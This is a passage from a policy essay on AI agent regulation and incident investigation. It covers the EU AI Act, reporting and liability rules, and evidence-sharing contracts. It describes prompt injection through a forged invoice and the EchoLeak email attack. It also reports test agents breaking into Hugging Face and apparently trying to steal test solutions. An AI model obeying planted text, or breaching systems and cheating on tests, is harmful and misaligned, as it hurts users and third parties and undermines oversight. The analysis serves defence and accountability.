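This duty applies to the provider of the original system. If the manufacturer built its payment agent directly on a model, there is no earlier system provider to ask.

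**Suppliers of models and tools.** Article 25(4) fills part of that gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. For the recruitment agent, the manufacturer would need agreements with the model provider and probably with the operator of the personnel system.

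Through such an agreement, the model provider would at least learn that its model is part of a high-risk system. The Act requires only the model provider to share information with the manufacturer, but the two companies could add a clause requiring the manufacturer to report back, such as with a yearly statement of which decisions a person approves. The AI Office can recommend voluntary template terms for these contracts, and it could include that clause. A small manufacturer is unlikely to negotiate its own terms with a large AI company, so the template terms may matter more than the freedom to agree on better ones.

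### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Because standards and national authorities weren't ready, the EU postponed them in a regulation that appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council set two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for AI systems that are high-risk because of EU product law

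Articles 12, 13, 19, 25, 26 and 27 take effect on these dates. Article 72 is in a part of the Act that already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems also takes effect on the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans, so sellers of recruitment agents could have as little as three months to use the template before their obligations begin. The amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26.

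Many agents will stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act applies to systems on the market or in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation, supplying one unit before the relevant date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. If the seller supplies its first recruitment agent in November 2027, it can still sell the same type and model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Agents for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

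This exception suits machines whose design is fixed at the factory better than it suits agents. Replacing an agent's underlying model may well be a significant change. But a customer that gives an old agent a more powerful account probably hasn't changed the seller's design, so the agent could become more dangerous and still be exempt.

### Singapore's framework and New York's law

Singapore addresses configurations much more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends choosing suitable tasks, limiting an agent's tools, data access and autonomy in advance, and defining the points at which a person must approve an action. It also covers testing and monitoring agents and training the people who use them.

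This advice applies to the payment agent because it isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses. A company following the framework would consider things like the manufacturer's spending limit, its service account and the employee who clicks "approve". But the framework is voluntary, so a company faces no fine for ignoring it and has no duty to tell the model provider what it decided if it does follow it.

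New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

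The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If an agent invites 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women to an interview, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.67. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

Its rules on data are more relevant to providers. Several employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit, but an employer that has already used the tool may do so only if it gave the auditor its own historical data. This gives deployers a reason to pool evidence, and an outsider can see patterns across many of them. The model provider can read the published summary, as anyone can, but it would learn only about outcomes and not about the accounts or approval steps behind them.

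New York's law also treats human involvement differently from the EU's draft guidelines. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the agent's score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion can therefore avoid the audit. But the employer decides how to describe that weight, and the earlier trial with professional analysts suggests that people may follow an agent far more often than a formal rule implies. The EU's approach is harder to avoid this way, but it gives employers less credit for adding a real human check.

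### Who should be responsible?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act divides responsibility in a way that doesn't suit agents. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. The researchers call the result a "many hands" problem, in which several companies shape an agent and duties to disclose information don't adequately make up for the fragmented responsibility.

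In the recruitment example, the model provider knows how the model behaves in tests, the seller knows the agent software, and the manufacturer knows the connected accounts and the recruiters. If the agent rejects qualified people, each company can truthfully say that it lacked something it needed to prevent this. The Act's disclosure duties help the manufacturer learn what the model provider and the seller know, but they do much less to inform the model provider and the seller.

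There is a good case for accepting this and holding the deployer responsible. The manufacturer decides whether to use an agent, which account to give it and whether anyone checks its work. It can fix a dangerous configuration within minutes, whereas a model provider might need months to retrain a model and would affect every other customer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and for an account with too many permissions that is plainly the deployer. Holding the deployer responsible also gives victims one company to turn to and protects privacy, since a provider that isn't answerable for its customers' choices has less reason to watch them.

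This argument is convincing for the payment agent. The manufacturer loses its own money if the agent pays a forger, so it has a reason to set limits even without a law. For the recruitment agent, the harm falls on applicants, who can't choose the configuration and may never find out why they were rejected. Legal duties are needed to give its deployer a reason to set limits.

The argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model. If a model misjudges one application in 10,000 in a way that ordinary checks would miss, a company with 600 applications a year would encounter the fault about once every 17 years and would probably take it for an odd mistake. Across 1,000 such companies, there would be 60 cases a year. No deployer can see the pattern alone, however strict the legal penalties, and a careful deployer may be no safer than a careless one. The surveys discussed earlier suggest that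 deployers may also not know their own agents' permissions, and small companies rarely have anyone who could test a model.

A law could separate responsibility from information, which both sides tend to treat as one question. The deployer could stay responsible for accounts and approvals, since it controls them, and also have to report a few facts about them to the system provider, who would pass totals on to the model provider. The model provider could then notice when many customers make the same dangerous choice or the same fault appears in many places, without becoming answerable for the manufacturer's choices.

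The EU could go some way toward this without rewriting the Act. It could use the post-market monitoring template to ask sellers to record how customers configure their agents, and add to the model contract terms a duty to pass on the totals. Both would take companies time, and the 2026 amendments were meant to reduce such burdens. Both would also cover only high-risk systems, so the model provider would learn how companies supervise agents that screen job applicants but not who approves agents' payments.

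## Reconstructing an incident when the evidence is split between companies

No law obliges the manufacturer to tell the model provider who approves its agent's payments, and this gap matters most when a payment goes wrong. An investigator then has to trace the bank transfer back through the records of several companies, each of which saw only part of what happened.

### One forged invoice and four sets of records

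Suppose the manufacturer runs its payment agent on another company's agent platform. On 1 March the agent reads the forged invoice from the first example, which gives a new bank account and contains a hidden line confirming the change. The agent pays the forger 40,000 euros. Nobody notices until 14 April, when the real supplier sends a reminder.

| Company | What it may hold | What it can't tell alone |
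|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the model received, its output and the model version | Whether anyone approved the payment or any money moved |
| Agent platform | The order of the steps, the approval click and the configuration version | What the service account was allowed to do |
| Manufacturer | The original invoice file and the approval rule | What text the model received after the platform converted the file |
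| Finance-system operator | The account that paid, its permissions and the bank account that received the money | Whether the agent or a person was using the account |

The model provider may have deleted its records by then. If it keeps them for 30 days, they were gone two weeks before anyone knew there was a problem.

Some of the most important questions need records from more than one company:

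- **Did the hidden line cause the payment?** An investigator needs the manufacturer's file, the text that the platform extracted from it, and the provider's model.
- **What did the employee approve?** The platform's log may show that employee 417 clicked "approve" at 14:32, but not whether the screen displayed the new bank account. The finance system shows where the money went, and only the employee knows what they checked.
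- **Could the finance system have stopped the payment?** Its operator knows whether it offers a check against the supplier's recorded account. The manufacturer should know why nobody switched it on.
- **Did the forger deceive other companies?** The operator could search its customers' payments for the same bank account. The provider could look for the same hidden line, if it still has the text.

### What an investigation needs

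Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how companies built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. They include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the software around the model.
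- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular deployment or task, such as unclear instructions, a tool with too much access or a web page with planted text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

In the invoice case, the platform's failure to remove hidden text would be a system factor. The forged invoice and a payment tool that accepts any bank account are contextual factors. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent may never have compared the new account with the supplier's record, or it may have found the mismatch and paid anyway because of the hidden text. Better instructions might prevent a skipped comparison, but an agent that ignores a mismatch it has found needs a hard limit in the payment tool.

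The model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through a task, could help tell these apart, but Ezell and colleagues warn that traces don't always reflect the reasoning that led to an action.

They recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it:

| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
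|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each other component |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings such as randomness | Training and evaluation details, records of changes, and secure access to the system in serious cases |
| Tools | Each tool's version, possible actions and access requirements | How the agent got access, what it tried to do, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

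The last row contains much of what a model provider can't see on a plain API. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and suggest that developers ask them to volunteer it. Their list has no separate entry for human approval, and logs from the agent software would include it only if that software handles approvals.

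Investigators may also want to run the agent again under the same conditions, which requires the complete inputs and the same model version. One replay of the forged invoice would prove little, because a model's output can vary from run to run. If the model accepts such an invoice once in a thousand attempts on average, 1,000 replays have only a 63% chance of reproducing the error.

Comparing many replays is more informative. If the agent pays the forger in 300 of 1,000 runs with the hidden line but only 2 of 1,000 without it, the hidden line very probably caused the difference. The comparison is impossible if the provider has retired the model or nobody kept the text that the platform sent.

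### Three incidents from 2025 and 2026

**EchoLeak, 2025.** Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The flaw was serious because Copilot had access to the inbox and other private information. Microsoft fixed it after the researchers reported it. The researchers could see the email and the result, while Microsoft had the logs and knew how its defences worked. Ezell and colleagues tested their framework on this case and found that public information wasn't enough to explain the failure. Copilot may have mistaken the email's hidden commands for a legitimate request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

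In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The tokens let them copy customer records from the Salesforce accounts that Drift's customers had connected to it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of hundreds of victims. It reported that it learned of the breach on 23 August, when Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, notified it. The attackers had deleted the export job they used at Cloudflare, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft from Salesforce's remaining logs.

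The attackers used the tokens directly, without going through the chat agent, so a model provider looking for suspicious requests would have found none. The best evidence was in the logs of Salesforce, the tool operator.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company could tell that an agent was responsible but not which model the agent used.

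On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had caused the incident during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and for the test OpenAI had made all of them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test.

This incident should have been one of the easier ones to trace, because OpenAI had trained the models and run the agents. If a customer had run the agents on a cloud platform that doesn't share traffic with the model's developer, the developer couldn't have found the source in its own records, and the cloud company or the customer would have had to look for it.

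METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, responded by urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated independently. The Decoder reports that METR mainly wants to know what drove the agents' behaviour. For an agent running in a customer's systems, investigators would also have to find out who gave it access and whether anyone was supposed to be monitoring it.

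### When companies have to report

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

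According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice requires incident reports to include the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. Signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also search outside sources, such as the press and incident databases, and give customers a way to report incidents. The manufacturer could use that channel to report the forged invoice, but the Code doesn't require it to.

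Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, who report to national authorities. The deadlines are similar:

| Event | Article 73 | Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

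Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for serious incidents that break EU law across several member states. Companies can send an incomplete first report to meet a deadline.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a report as soon as the system provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Code's threshold is similar. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as covering cases where the model caused the harm or is reasonably suspected of having caused it. But the Code's deadlines run from when the signatory, the model provider, learns that its model was involved, so they don't start if nobody tells it.

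The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without the incident. Indirect causes also count, such as when a recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their gender and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

This test can identify several causes of the same harm. In the invoice case, the loss would not have happened if the model had rejected the invoice, if the employee had checked the bank account, or if the payment tool had used only the account on record. The test doesn't show which company should have prevented the loss.

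The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' incorrect and unexpected use or unexpected errors. To tell whether an incident involving a high-risk agent is reportable, a company might therefore have to know who chose an account's permissions and whether the instructions allowed those permissions. The system provider often doesn't have that information in the first days after an incident.

Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the system provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A manufacturer that uses an AI agent for recruitment could then have to investigate software it didn't write.

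Before informing the authorities, the system provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the incident's causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and edited log files as possible alterations of this kind. Companies naturally respond to an incident by changing these things, so they should copy the configuration and logs before starting repairs, though stopping the harm may be more urgent than making a perfect copy.

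**Status of the guidance.** The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka) wrote after the 2026 amendments, still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The duty to report serious incidents takes effect with the other rules for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest.

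None of these rules clearly covers the forged invoice. The payment agent isn't high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply. A single loss of 40,000 euros would probably not be serious enough for Article 55 either. The draft's criteria for serious harm to property include repair costs and whether the damaged object still works, but don't mention stolen money.

Even for incidents that the rules cover, regulators depend on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their safety practices in response.

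### What missing evidence does to a claim for damages

To get its 40,000 euros back from the platform or the model provider, the manufacturer would have to rely on its contracts and national law. The company making a claim generally has to prove it, so a missing log can weaken the manufacturer's case even if another company deleted the log.

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, make claims easier to prove for individuals but not for companies. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data.

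Suppose the platform also sells a household version of its agent, which files bills, and the agent deletes a customer's family photos. The customer's claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then require the seller to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
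3. If the seller fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the customer shows that what it presumes is likely.

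The seller can try to rebut each presumption. A legal commentary on Mondaq says that claimants need only argue that proof is excessively difficult, and that someone harmed by an AI system shouldn't have to explain precisely how it works.

The disclosure rule covers evidence that a company has, so it is unclear what happens when a company never kept a log. The customer may then have to rely on the fifth step. But a seller without logs would also struggle to rebut the presumption, so keeping no logs is a risky defence.

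The model provider can also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective. A hosted model may well count as a component, since the directive's definition includes digital services that a product needs to work, but courts have yet to decide this. The provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the seller's instructions.

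To prove that, the provider may need to show what the agent's tools did and which actions ran without confirmation. A provider that serves its model through a plain API doesn't have this evidence, and could lose the case because it doesn't know how the seller configured the agent.

If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either one, and the company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. An act by an outsider, such as a hacker, doesn't reduce what the companies owe the customer. The customer's own fault may reduce it, for example if the customer had switched off a deletion warning. The seller would need a record of who changed that setting and when.

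### Contract clauses that preserve and share evidence

Under the directive, companies can't use a contract to limit their liability to the injured customer, but they can agree in advance on how to investigate. The European Union's rule on supplier agreements for high-risk systems doesn't mention preserving evidence after an incident. For an agent outside the high-risk category, such as the payment agent, both the investigation and the preservation of evidence depend on what the companies negotiate.

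These clauses would have helped with the forged invoice:

| Clause | Effect in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Each company tells the others about a suspected incident within 24 hours | All four know by 15 April |
| On request, a company stops deleting records of the sessions concerned | The platform and the finance-system operator keep what they still have |
| Records of payment calls last at least 90 days | The model's inputs and outputs still exist on 14 April |
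| All companies record the same session number | Nobody has to match records by time and amount |
| An independent investigator may see the records under a duty of confidentiality | The companies don't have to show one another their trade secrets |
| The provider keeps the model version available for replays | The investigator can test whether the hidden line caused the payment |

Unpaid invoices, for example, may take two or three months to come to light. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, a request to preserve them would come too late. How long a provider should keep records therefore depends on how long the harm usually takes to be discovered. Keeping every record for months would raise the same privacy objections as provider monitoring, so only records of actions such as payments should be kept that long.

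A manufacturer that can't get these clauses can still save its own copy of each request and reply, if its platform allows it. Under zero data retention, that copy may be the only one, and the other companies might then suspect the manufacturer of altering it.

A provider could remove much of that suspicion without keeping any invoices. If the contract allowed it, the provider could store only a fingerprint calculated from the text of each request and reply. When the manufacturer later produced its copy, the provider would calculate that copy's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. A match would show that the same text had passed through the provider's servers on 1 March.
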